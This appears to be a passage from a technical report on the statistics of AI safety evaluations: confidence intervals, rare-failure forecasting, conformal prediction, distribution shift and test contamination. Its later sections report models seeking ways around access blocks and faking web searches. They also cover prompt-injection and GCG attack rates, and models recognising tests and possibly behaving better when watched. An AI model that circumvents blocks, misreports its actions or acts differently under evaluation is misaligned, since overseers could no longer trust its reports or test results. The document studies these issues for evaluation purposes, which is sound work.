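Each score in a failure rate is 0 or 1, so a rare, very large loss can't dominate the average. But many evaluators report failure rates with error bars that are accurate only for large samples. The usual 95% interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent scores are roughly normally distributed.

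Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, used simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions to measure how often 95% intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) contain a model's true accuracy. For each simulated test, they drew the true accuracy at random between 0 and 1 and generated independent right or wrong answers. With 100 questions, the interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, also fell short of 95%.

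On a real tool-use benchmark of 20 questions, some intervals shrank to zero width because every result was the same.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements:

- The Wilson interval contains every rate p for which the observed rate is within 1.96 standard errors of p, where the standard error is computed from p itself. It doesn't collapse when there are no failures.
- The Bayesian interval starts by treating all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely and updates on the results.

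They prefer both to the exact Clopper–Pearson interval, which they consider too wide. That preference makes sense for accuracy scores, but their coverage figures are averages over all true rates from 0 to 1. A safety evaluator cares about rates close to zero, where the picture is different. For a true failure rate of 0.1% and 1,000 independent prompts, the binomial formula gives these figures:

| 95% interval | How often it contains the true rate | Upper end after a clean run |
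|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 63% | 0% |
| Wilson | 92% | 0.38% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 92% | 0.37% |
| Clopper–Pearson, two-sided | 98% | 0.37% |

The normal approximation fails here mainly because 37% of tests contain no failures. A larger test has the same problem at lower failure rates. With a million prompts, the interval misses the true rate at least half the time if that rate is about 0.7 in a million.

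The Wilson and Bayesian intervals miss the true failure rate only when the test contains three or more failures, so their errors make the system look worse than it is. But only the Clopper–Pearson interval has at least 95% coverage at every true rate, which a guarantee requires. When a test has no failures, this interval is no wider than the others, so safety evaluators lose little by using it.

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated tests in which questions came in groups of varying difficulty. When the test was small, only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave correct coverage, and Miller's clustered standard errors did not. The Bayesian model's accuracy depends on how well its assumptions about the groups match reality, and the simulated data matched them exactly.

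### Forecasting the worst queries

A test of 1,000 prompts that produces no harmful replies can't support a claim about the worst prompt in a million. A query that produced a harmless reply still has some probability of producing a harmful one, and this probability differs between queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) add an assumption about the tail of the distribution of these probabilities. Under that assumption, the highest probabilities in a small test may indicate how much higher they would go in a large deployment.

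Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Their method assumes that, for high scores,

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to rarer queries. The motivation is extreme-value theory, which shows that under fairly general conditions the largest values in big samples follow one of three types of distribution. The straight line corresponds to one of them, the Gumbel type.

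The line means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose one query in 100 has a probability of at least 10^(−8), and one in 1,000 has at least 10^(−6). The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, so the forecast is 10^(−4.5) for one query in 10,000 and about 10^(−3.4), or 1 in 2,400, for one in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on queries that asked Claude models for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. In most tests, p was the probability of one particular harmful reply, because calculating that takes little compute. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of 10 of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the highest p among 90,000.

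The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude across the settings. If 72% of them were off by at most one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that an underestimate can hide a real failure, while an overestimate causes false alarms or wasted auditing.

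The forecasts were more accurate in a smaller experiment where Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies and checked them for a key word. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude. The researchers acknowledge that the forecasts depend heavily on which ten queries rank highest, and that they did not test deployment queries that differ in kind from the test queries.

Angell and colleagues replaced the single fixed reply with estimates of the probability of any harmful reply. They paraphrased 309 harmful queries 25 times each, then used 30% of the results to accurately predict the worst case in the other 70%. This is a mild test of extrapolation, because the predicted set was only 2.3 times as large as the first. They also split the queries at random, so paraphrases of the same query could fall into both sets.

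*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) reports a harder test, which used 85,601 real user prompts that a moderation system had marked as toxic. Here p is the probability that the model's reply starts with an offensive word. For all eleven models, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters, the forecast of the highest p was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the true value was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast, with no consistent trend by model size. The tests contained only 44 prompts, fewer than Jones and colleagues used, which probably made the errors larger.

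Schwarzer and Niekum also explain that chance variation in the top scores makes the fitted line too steep on average, which pushes forecasts up. This may be why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too high more often than too low. The forecast can be wrong in either direction if the tail is not straight, which is the case for normal, lognormal and bounded scores, among others.

The third source of error is a rare kind of prompt that the test happens to miss. The line then describes only the common prompts, and the forecast can be far too low. Bahadur and Savage's proof uses the same construction, a rare component that the sample almost never contains. Schwarzer and Niekum conclude that if a model's scores on common prompts carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only common prompts can succeed.

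They propose instead to fine-tune the model until the line fits. This reduced the squared forecast error on toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2 and barely changed the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts. The training has to include examples of the rare prompts, so it cannot protect against a kind of failure that nobody has thought to collect examples of.

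## Exchangeability in conformal prediction

The conformal prediction guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of the data stays the same when the data are reordered. It doesn't limit how large a score can be or how heavy the tail of the score distribution is. Conformal theorems normally state the exchangeability condition, and the conditions they leave out tend to be smaller, such as the absence of tied scores.

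### Exchangeable, independent and stationary data

Independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) draws are always exchangeable, but exchangeable draws need not be independent. Suppose someone draws balls without replacement from an urn holding 10 red balls and 90 white ones. Considered on its own, each draw has a 10% chance of being red. After a red first ball, the chance that the next is red falls to 9/99, or about 9.1%, so the draws are dependent. They are still exchangeable, because the order of the colours doesn't affect the probability of a sequence. For example, red then white has probability (10/100)(90/99), which equals the probability of white then red, (90/100)(10/99).

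A sequence is stationary if a stretch of any given length has the same distribution wherever it starts. Every exchangeable sequence is stationary, but most stationary time series are not exchangeable. Suppose each hour at an online service is either busy or calm, the first hour is equally likely to be either, and each later hour has a 90% chance of being like the one before. This sequence is stationary, and every hour has a 50% chance of being busy. The pattern busy, busy, calm has probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.045, while busy, calm, busy has probability 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005. Both patterns contain two busy hours and one calm one, so they would be equally likely if the sequence were exchangeable.

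### De Finetti's theorem

If we draw one coin at random from the bag with two biased coins and toss it repeatedly, the tosses are dependent but exchangeable, because the order of heads and tails carries no information. By de Finetti's theorem, every infinite exchangeable sequence can be generated in a similar way, by picking a distribution at random and then drawing independently from it.

De Finetti's theorem fails for finite sequences. For example, when both balls are drawn from an urn containing one red and one white, the two draws are exchangeable but cannot both be red. If the draws were independent given some randomly chosen chance p of red, the probability of two reds would be the average of p². That average is zero only if p is always zero, which is impossible because the first ball is red half the time.

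Freer (2026), in *Three Roads to de Finetti’s Theorem in Lean 4*, formalized the theorem in three months with extensive use of Claude and GPT models. The library has over 42,000 lines and contains three different proofs, two of them only for real-valued sequences whose squares have finite averages. The general statement in the library, *Exchangeability*, has these hypotheses:

- The sequence is infinite and exchangeable.
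- Each variable in it is measurable.
- The values lie in a non-empty standard Borel space, meaning one with the same measurable sets, up to relabelling, as a Borel set of real numbers. Numbers, vectors and finite strings of text all qualify.
- The underlying sample space is also standard Borel.

Textbooks usually require only the values to be standard Borel, and the theorem can fail without that requirement. The extra condition on the sample space is only a mild restriction, because a user can take the set of all value sequences as the sample space, and this is standard Borel whenever the values are.

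A deployed chatbot's stream of prompts has no fixed end, so assuming exchangeability amounts to assuming that the prompts are independent draws from one unknown distribution. Exchangeability is a meaningfully weaker assumption mainly for finite pools, such as a benchmark that an evaluator shuffles and splits in two.

### The proof with 99 calibration points

An evaluator has 99 multiple-choice questions with known answers and wants prediction sets that contain the correct answer 90% of the time. The score of an answer is one minus the probability the model assigns to it. The evaluator computes the score of the correct answer to each question and takes the 90th smallest as the threshold, because 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. For a new question, the prediction set contains every answer whose score is at or below the threshold. In the proof, the new question is the hundredth data point.

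1. Apply one score function, fixed before calibration, to all 100 points. The set for the new question contains the correct answer exactly when that answer's score is at most the threshold.
2. Replace the threshold with the 90th smallest of all 100 scores. This changes nothing. If the new score is above the old threshold, at least 90 scores lie below it, so it is above the new threshold too. If it is not, at most 89 scores lie below it, so it is at most the new threshold.
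3. Call a score "low" if it is at most the 90th smallest of the 100. At least 90 scores are always low, so the 100 separate probabilities of being low add up to at least 90.
4. By exchangeability, these 100 probabilities are equal. Each is therefore at least 90%, including the one for the new question.
5. If no two scores are equal, exactly 90 are low, and coverage is exactly 90%.

For n calibration points without ties, the same argument gives a coverage equal to (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up to a whole number, then divided by n + 1. Rounding up adds less than 1/(n + 1) to the coverage, which explains the upper bound that Angelopoulos and Bates state.

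The argument does not use independence, so *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) calls the i.i.d. assumption sufficient but stronger than necessary.

They also build the score function from a separate half of the data, which step 1 requires. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) explains that exchangeable data give exchangeable scores because the same function applies to every point. If a developer fine-tunes the model on the 99 calibration questions, the model may answer those almost perfectly and the new question badly. In *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) show that, in the worst case, each calibration point used to fit the score function can raise the safe threshold by one rank, and if all of them were used, only an infinite threshold is safe.

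An infinite threshold, which lets every possible answer into the set, is also the only option when there are too few calibration points. A 90% target needs at least 9 points and a 99.9% target needs at least 999. The introductory version of the algorithm in Angelopoulos and colleagues omits this case. With five calibration scores and a 90% target, it sets the threshold to the sixth smallest score, which does not exist.

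Ties are common with coarse scores. Suppose the correct answer has a score of 0 on 95% of questions and 1 on the rest. The threshold is then usually 0, and coverage is about 95%, well above the upper bound of 91%.

Some printed proofs assume, without saying so, that no scores are tied. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) proves coverage by stating that the new score's rank is uniformly distributed between 1 and n + 1, and that the probability of coverage therefore equals the ratio for data without ties. That equality fails in the example with scores of 0 and 1. The proof therefore contains a false step, but the proposition is still true because it claims only that coverage is at least 1 − α, which holds with or without ties. Yang and colleagues state that ties can break the equality and the upper bound but not the lower bound.

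### Coverage with one particular calibration set

The 90% is an average over calibration sets, and the coverage of the threshold from any one set may be higher or lower.

If the draws are independent and the scores have no ties, the distribution of this coverage is known exactly. Replace each score with the share of the population that scores at or below it. The 99 calibration scores become 99 independent random numbers, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The coverage of the threshold is the 90th smallest of these numbers, and it follows a distribution called Beta(90, 10), with mean 0.9 and standard deviation

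√(0.9 × 0.1 / 101) ≈ 0.030

or about 3 percentage points. About 46% of calibration sets give coverage below 90%, and about 6% give coverage below 85%. With 999 points the standard deviation falls to about 1 point.

An evaluator who wants a PAC guarantee can choose a higher threshold. Yang and colleagues give a rule that works even with ties. The threshold is the r-th smallest calibration score, where r is the smallest rank that a binomial count, with n trials and success probability equal to the target coverage, has at most a δ chance of reaching. With 99 calibration points, a 90% target and δ = 0.05, this is the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th. Coverage is then at least 90% for at least about 97.5% of calibration sets. The drawback is larger prediction sets, since average coverage rises to 95%.

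Exchangeability is not enough for these results. Suppose an evaluator has exactly 100 questions with different scores, picks 99 at random for calibration and tests the remaining one. The points are exchangeable, and coverage is 90% on average. But the calibration set determines which question remains, so the coverage given that set is either 0% or 100%. Replacing "i.i.d." with "exchangeable" throughout a paper, to make its theorems look more general, would therefore make the Beta result false.

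### Coverage for one particular input

A method can also reach 90% coverage by covering nine-tenths of users every time and the remaining tenth never. The theorem guarantees only marginal coverage, which is an average over all inputs. A safety evaluator would prefer conditional coverage, which is 90% coverage at each input.

When inputs almost never repeat, no useful method can guarantee conditional coverage for every distribution. Suppose a method did guarantee 90% conditional coverage. Take any answer y and any small region that contains one input in 100,000, and change the distribution so that y is the correct answer throughout the region. A set of 99 calibration points has less than a 0.1% chance of including an input from the region, so the change almost never affects the calibration data. Under the changed distribution, the method must include y in its prediction set at least 90% of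 the time for inputs in the region. It must therefore include y at least 89.9% of the time under the original distribution, where y may be absurd. Since y could be any answer, the method's prediction sets are nearly useless. Bahadur and Savage's theorem has a similar proof, with a rare huge loss in place of the rare region.

Conditional coverage can be achieved under further assumptions. *A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores* (2026) assumes a structure that makes the scores pivotal, meaning that their distribution is the same at every input, so marginal and conditional coverage coincide. This is a strong assumption for a language model, whose errors depend heavily on the topic.

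A more modest option is to calibrate separately within a few groups chosen in advance, such as medical and legal questions. The rank argument then applies within each group, but every group needs its own calibration points.

### Machine-checked proofs

The coverage proof is short and mostly a counting argument, so it should be easier to formalize than de Finetti's theorem, but existing formal work on conformal prediction is patchy.

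Coretto counted forty-four axioms in the whole StatLean library, so a given conformal theorem there could depend on several of them or on none.

Yang and colleagues checked part of their theory in Lean. They state that "the paper is not fully formally verified" and give the status of each claim in a table. Their setting has several stages, each using only the cases that passed the earlier ones. They proved in Lean, from Mathlib alone, the lemma that counts ordered scores and the rule for when a threshold is finite. The main coverage theorem, however, takes two probabilistic steps as named hypotheses. One of these, proved only on paper, is that the cases that survive selection are exchangeable with the new case.

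That hypothesis matters because exchangeability is easily lost between stages. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, 40 calibration points set a threshold that half the population should pass. The points at or below it then set a second threshold, which half the remaining population should pass. Coverage after both stages should be at least 25% but is 10/41, or about 24.4%. The point that set the first threshold always passes it, so the surviving points are no longer exchangeable with a new case that passes. Lean checks the fraction 10/41, given exchangeable points with distinct scores.

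*Calibrated for Which Policy?* (Mittal and Gupta, 2026) formalizes some results about conformal prediction on shifted data. Its Lean code takes the central coverage inequality as an explicit premise and proves the algebra around it for finite sets of inputs.

Other Lean libraries have stronger foundations but cover different subjects. *StatsMLlib* has 90 modules, with no axioms of its own and no unfinished proofs. Its stated scope is probability, high-dimensional statistics, empirical processes and learning theory. *FormalSLT* lists modules for VC dimension, Rademacher complexity and sequential confidence bounds, but none for conformal prediction.

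### Measured coverage in language models

Conformal factuality, which Mohri and Hashimoto proposed in 2024, is one of several adaptations of conformal prediction to language models. It makes an answer less specific, for instance by deleting doubtful claims, until what remains is correct at a chosen rate. Deleting everything also satisfies the guarantee, so a filter's coverage means little without a measure of how much useful text it keeps.

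Other methods let the model abstain when its confidence is too low. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) derives a lower limit on how often any such method must abstain. For example, if a model is wrong on 30% of questions and its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, no threshold brings the error rate of the accepted answers down to 10%, so the only way to meet that target is to abstain on every question. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tunes its abstention threshold on held-out data, as conformal methods do, but does not claim conformal validity, and gives distribution shift as one reason.

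In *CAS*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2026) use conformal prediction to decide how many retrieved documents the model in a search agent should read. They calibrate on 239 queries with a target coverage of 80% and quote an error margin of 0.026 for the actual coverage. That margin is one standard deviation of the Beta distribution for 239 points, so about a third of calibration sets would give coverage outside it even if every condition held.

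It is doubtful that the conditions hold. A second language model produced many of the 239 queries by splitting up 150 original questions, so some queries came from the same question. That model also decided which documents counted as correct. The agent writes its own queries, which may differ from these 239. The original questions came from two datasets, but the main results cover seven. Those results report the accuracy of the agent's answers instead of coverage, so the improvement in accuracy is not evidence for the 80% guarantee.

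Studies that measure coverage usually shuffle one pool of questions and split it into calibration and test sets. The shuffle makes the two sets exchangeable regardless of how the pool was assembled. If the evaluator also scores both sets the same way, average coverage must meet the target, so a good result confirms little more than that the code works.

Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, ran the same trained models on the same questions and varied only the temperature, which controls how widely a model spreads its probability over possible answers, and the quantization, the precision of the stored weights. Eight small language models, with up to about 7 billion parameters, answered multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro at a temperature of 0.5 and with 4-bit weights. The target coverage was 90%.

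| Settings used for calibration | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Same as in deployment | 90.2% |
| Different, average of 11 alternatives | 63.9% |
| Different, worst alternative | 50.8% |

Changing the temperature after calibration can remove the correct answer from the prediction set. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives the correct answer a probability of 20% and a wrong one 80%, odds of 1 to 4. At temperature 2 the odds become 1 to 2, so the correct answer's score, which is 1 minus its probability, is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. At temperature 0.5 the odds become 1 to 16, and the score is 1 − 1/17, or about 0.94. A threshold of 0.8 calibrated at temperature 2 would include the correct answer there but exclude it at 0.5.

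The size of the effect varied across models and benchmarks. Some mismatches reduced coverage only slightly, and others raised it above the target.

Changing the temperature changes the score function, which the theorem requires to be the same for the calibration data and the new point. This requirement is easy to overlook because it is in the notation, where a single letter s stands for the score function in both cases. The questions and their correct answers also remain exchangeable throughout, as the theorem requires, so it still seems to apply.

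Coverage can also fail when the calibration text differs from the test text. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tested factuality filters on three datasets, with calibration claims either from the same source as the test claims or from Mohri and Hashimoto's earlier study. The filters were not robust to the change of source.

### The total-variation bound

If calibration and deployment differ only slightly, coverage can fall only slightly. The total-variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. Suppose the calibration points are independent draws from a distribution P and the new point comes from Q. If the new point came from P, coverage would be at least 1 − α. For any fixed calibration set, "the prediction set contains the correct answer" is an event about the new point, so switching from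 P to Q lowers its probability by at most the distance between them. Coverage is therefore at least

1 − α − TV(P, Q)

With a 90% target and a distance of 0.05, coverage is at least 85%.

Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani proved a more flexible version in 2023, for data in which every point may have a different distribution. The user gives each calibration point a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and the new point has weight 1. The threshold is then a weighted quantile of the calibration scores. Let dᵢ be the total-variation distance between the full list of points and the same list with point i and the new point swapped. Coverage is at least

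1 − α − Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

For exchangeable data, every dᵢ is zero and the usual guarantee holds. For independent points, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of point i and the new point.

Giving recent points more weight helps when data drift. Suppose 99 independent calibration points arrived one per day, and the distribution moves by at most 0.001 in total variation each day. With equal weights, the lower bound on coverage is about 80%. If each point instead has 95% of the weight of the next day's point, the bound rises to about 86%.

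The user has to fix the weights before seeing the data, but can compute the threshold without knowing any distances. Turning the formula into a number such as 86% requires a limit on the drift, and calibration data alone can't provide one for future data.

For text, the distance in such a bound has to be defined carefully. *C-GRPO* (2026) uses a bound of this kind for a language model calibrated on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested on other benchmarks, including hard science questions. Coverage stayed above the bound in every test. But if two benchmarks have no questions in common, the total-variation distance between them is 1, the maximum, and the bound is useless. A smaller distance has to be measured on some summary of the questions, such as their scores. This is legitimate because conformal coverage depends only on the scores, but calculating the scores of correct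 answers in deployment requires knowing those answers.

### Weighted conformal prediction

If an evaluator knows how the mix of inputs has changed, reweighting can restore the full guarantee. Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, weights each calibration point by the probability of its input in deployment divided by its probability in calibration. Suppose 10% of calibration questions are medical but 50% of deployed ones are. Each medical question gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each other question gets 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The threshold is the weighted 90% quantile, with the new point's weight placed at infinity.

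The method requires three things:

- The ratio of the two probabilities for each input. An evaluator can estimate it from unlabelled inputs by training a classifier to tell the two sources apart.
- An unchanged relationship between inputs and correct answers.
- Calibration data that cover every kind of input found in deployment. No weight can make up for a kind of prompt that never occurred in calibration.

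Mittal and Gupta tested weighting on a model that predicts what a robot arm's camera will see next. They used 192 recorded movements and made large movements rarer in calibration and more common in deployment. The target coverage was 90%, with 500 calibration draws.

| Distance between calibration and deployment | Ordinary coverage | Coverage with estimated weights | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
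| 0% | 90.2% | 90.3% | 500 |
| 24.6% | 81.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 46.4% | 69.0% | 91.8% | 175 |
| 63.7% | 55.0% | 90.9% | 73 |

In the last row, the simple total-variation bound guarantees only 26.3% coverage, and actual coverage was much higher. Weighting restored coverage to the target but reduced the effective sample size from 500 calibration points to 73. Capping the weights at 5 raised the effective sample size to 125, but coverage fell to 83.8% because the capped weights correspond to a different mix of movements from the one in deployment.

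Mittal and Gupta also prove a bound for estimated weights. Such weights are exactly right for some other deployment distribution, and coverage falls short of the target by at most the total-variation distance between that distribution and the real one. In the last row of the table, this distance was 0.9%.

The experiment suited the method because the researchers created the shift themselves through a single known feature, which the classifier used. Nobody can describe the difference between test prompts and real users' prompts that simply. An error in the estimated ratio reduces coverage, and the evaluator can't detect the loss without labels from deployment.

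Weighting also does not help with the failure that Doula and Mühlhäuser found. Their questions came from the same distribution in calibration and deployment, so every weight equals 1 and the threshold does not change. They suggest calibrating once for each setting that might occur and using the highest threshold. Coverage is then at least 90% under any of those settings, but the sets are larger. The operator has to know the settings in advance and have calibration data for each.

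Adaptive conformal inference, a method by Gibbs and Candès from 2021, requires no knowledge of the shift beforehand. It keeps a working error level αₜ and updates it after every prediction:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(ρ − errₜ)

Here ρ is the target error rate, γ is a small step size, and errₜ is 1 if the last set missed the correct answer and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers the working error level, which makes the next set larger. The working level always stays within or close to the range from 0 to 1, so the average error rate must approach ρ over time for any sequence of data. With γ = 0.005, it is within about 2 percentage points of ρ after 10,000 predictions. The method needs the correct answer after each prediction, and a chatbot's operator rarely learns it. The guarantee also covers only the long-run average, so the method could miss many answers in a row after a sudden change and offset those misses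 later with sets that contain every possible answer.

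## Whether test inputs represent deployment

If a system passes all 1,000 test prompts, the evaluator can bound its failure rate at 0.30% for the population those prompts were drawn from. Applying that bound to deployment also requires assuming that the prompts were drawn from the deployment population and that the system behaves in deployment as it did in the test.

### One symbol for two settings

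In a formal version of the theorem, μ, say, denotes the probability measure on outcomes. The hypotheses are that each test result is an independent draw from μ, and the conclusion bounds the probability of failure under μ. Neither refers to deployment, so a reader who takes μ to describe "our customers" has added an unstated premise that the test inputs represent deployment.

An author can expose the premise that test inputs represent deployment by using a separate symbol, ν, for the distribution of deployment inputs. Lean then rejects any step from a bound on μ to a bound on ν until the author adds a hypothesis that connects them, such as ν = μ or a limit on the total-variation distance between them. This hypothesis is about who will use the system and how it will run, so no theorem in Mathlib can prove it, and only evidence about actual use can support it.

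*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) measures a model's average failure rate over 90 prompts, with 9,000 replies in all, and multiplies it by a volume of queries to get the expected number of incidents in deployment. This estimate relies on the easily overlooked assumption that users' prompts cause failures as often, on average, as those 90 do.

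### When 2% of inputs are untested

Suppose the evaluator drew the prompts at random from 98% of what users will send, and the other 2% had no chance of selection. The bound of 0.30% applies to the 98%. Nothing is known about the rest, so the system might fail on all of it:

0.98 × 0.30% + 0.02 × 100% ≈ 2.3%

A larger test barely helps, since the ceiling would still be 2.0% after a million prompts without a failure. Knowing something about the missing inputs helps much more. For example, if the system is known to fail on at most a tenth of them, the ceiling is about 0.49%. If the evaluator had sampled from all inputs, about 20 of the 1,000 prompts would have come from the missing 2%, and the 0.30% bound would have applied to all inputs.

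Even very large samples of real traffic have gaps of this kind. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often new OpenAI models would misbehave. Their method, deployment simulation, cuts off a real conversation after a user's message and has the new model write the next reply. They excluded traffic from business customers, temporary chats, software that calls the model directly, and conversations with attached files, and they describe their estimates as most representative of the remaining traffic.

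### Test items in the training data

If a model saw a test prompt and a good answer during training, its reply is weak evidence of how it will answer new prompts. Suppose 40% of the 1,000 prompts leaked, at random, and the model always passes those. A test with no failures then gives an upper limit of 0.50% on the failure rate for new prompts, instead of 0.30%. This is the same limit as with the judge that catches only 60% of harmful answers. If 95% of the prompts leaked, the limit is about 6%.

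Evaluators seldom know what share of a test has leaked into a model's training data. For example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, and its *System Card* (2026) gives a knowledge cutoff of June 2026. Any test that was on the public internet before the cutoff may be in the model's training data.

Leaked information about how tests work can have a similar effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Deckenbach and colleagues suggesting that models that learn during training how evaluations are designed may behave more safely on them, even if their reasoning never mentions a test. Removing exact copies of test prompts from the training data wouldn't prevent this.

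A model can't have memorized test items that were written after its training finished. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes two tests built this way. One starts just after an access error or a policy warning has blocked the model. GPT-6 Astra looked for a way around the barrier in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Training on similar situations may still have contributed to the improvement.

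### Users who search for failures

Some users want the system to fail and keep trying until it does. If the failure rate is 0.30%, a user who sends random prompts has an even chance of causing at least one failure within 231 attempts. Users who learn from each reply will usually need fewer.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* reports results on a benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the attempts are independent, a success rate of only 0.6% per attempt would produce the lower figure.

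Prompts found by automated search can affect a model very differently from other prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum measured how likely a model was to leak a secret password. One family of prompts never raised the probability above 0.007. Prompts from GCG, a program that searches for strings of characters that make a model misbehave, raised it above 0.5 for 25 of 40 passwords. Only four of the 891 prompts in each simulated deployment came from GCG, so a random sample of 100 would miss all four more than 60% of the time.

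A sample of last month's traffic can also underrepresent attacks that have since spread. When someone publishes a successful attack, other people copy it, and a prompt that was one in a million becomes common. The target population therefore depends on which failures the system has. OpenAI also runs tests in which an automated attacker gets a fixed number of attempts and adapts to the replies. A bound from such a test doesn't require a forecast of users' prompts, but it assumes that real attackers are no more skilled or persistent than the automated one.

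### Changes after testing

A deployed system combines a model with instructions, tools, filters and sampling settings, and any of these can change the failure rate. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with and without a policy that tells them when to ask for the user's approval. The policy reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of bad outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, but GPT-6 Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. A correction measured on one model may therefore not apply to the next.

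Sometimes a test covers more than one model. When a safety filter flags a request to Claude Fable 5, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, may answer instead. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, this happened on roughly 8% of the tasks in one widely used index. A score that includes those answers measures both models and the filter together, and it could change if Anthropic adjusted the filter.

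Williams and colleagues measured how much harm a mismatch in the surrounding software does to a forecast. They compared three rates for GPT-5.4:

- the rate when GPT-5.4 answered conversations from its predecessor's users, which was the forecast
- the rate when it answered conversations from its own users in the same test software
- the rate in actual use

The gap between the forecast and the second rate comes from the change in conversations, and the gap between the second rate and the rate in actual use comes from differences in software. Those software differences caused most of the largest errors. The largest was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. With perfectly matched software, no forecast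 would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

That result covers one model and one change of users, only months apart. The mix of prompts matters more over longer periods. Williams and colleagues' forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 when they used WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 when they used recent traffic. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) also found that larger natural shifts between training data and users' prompts were associated with worse performance after release.

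Rates of misbehaviour can also change without a new model. For the typical category of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues found more variation during one model's deployment than between one model and the next. They caution that OpenAI updated its system prompts during those periods, so users may not be responsible for all of the variation. Whatever the cause, a guarantee's bound from launch week may be out of date a month later.

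### Models that recognize tests

In 2025, Needham and colleagues gave frontier models transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Donnelly and colleagues report that the models did well above chance. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with GPT-5.2. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of the conversations in every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py" made many tests recognizable. The real conversations it mislabeled came mostly from users who were trying out the model or doing schoolwork.

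A model that can recognize a test when asked may not notice one while working. Evaluators usually look for signs of noticing in the model's written reasoning. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* reports Apollo's view that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, given these results and the short testing period.

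However, a model's written reasoning may not show that it has recognized a test. Donnelly and colleagues cite results from the UK AI Security Institute on two Anthropic models. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%. Yet the share of interactions in which the model raised the possibility of a test unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

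*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found a similar gap in six open models. A simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the models' internal activations, but at least 93.9% of each model's outputs showed no sign that the model was aware of being tested. The prompts whose activations looked most like those of a test were rarely the ones on which a model mentioned a test.

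Suppose a model fails only when it doesn't recognize a prompt as a test. If it recognizes 98.9% of test prompts, only about 11 prompts in a clean run of 1,000 provide evidence about its failure rate on unrecognized prompts. The 0.30% ceiling applies to the failure rate across all test prompts, which is 1.1% of the rate on unrecognized ones, so the rate on unrecognized prompts could be as high as 27%. If the model recognizes every test, the run places no limit on that rate. Assuming that the model never fails on recognized tests gives the worst case, and how close real models come to it depends on how much recognition changes their behavior.

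### Whether recognition changes behaviour

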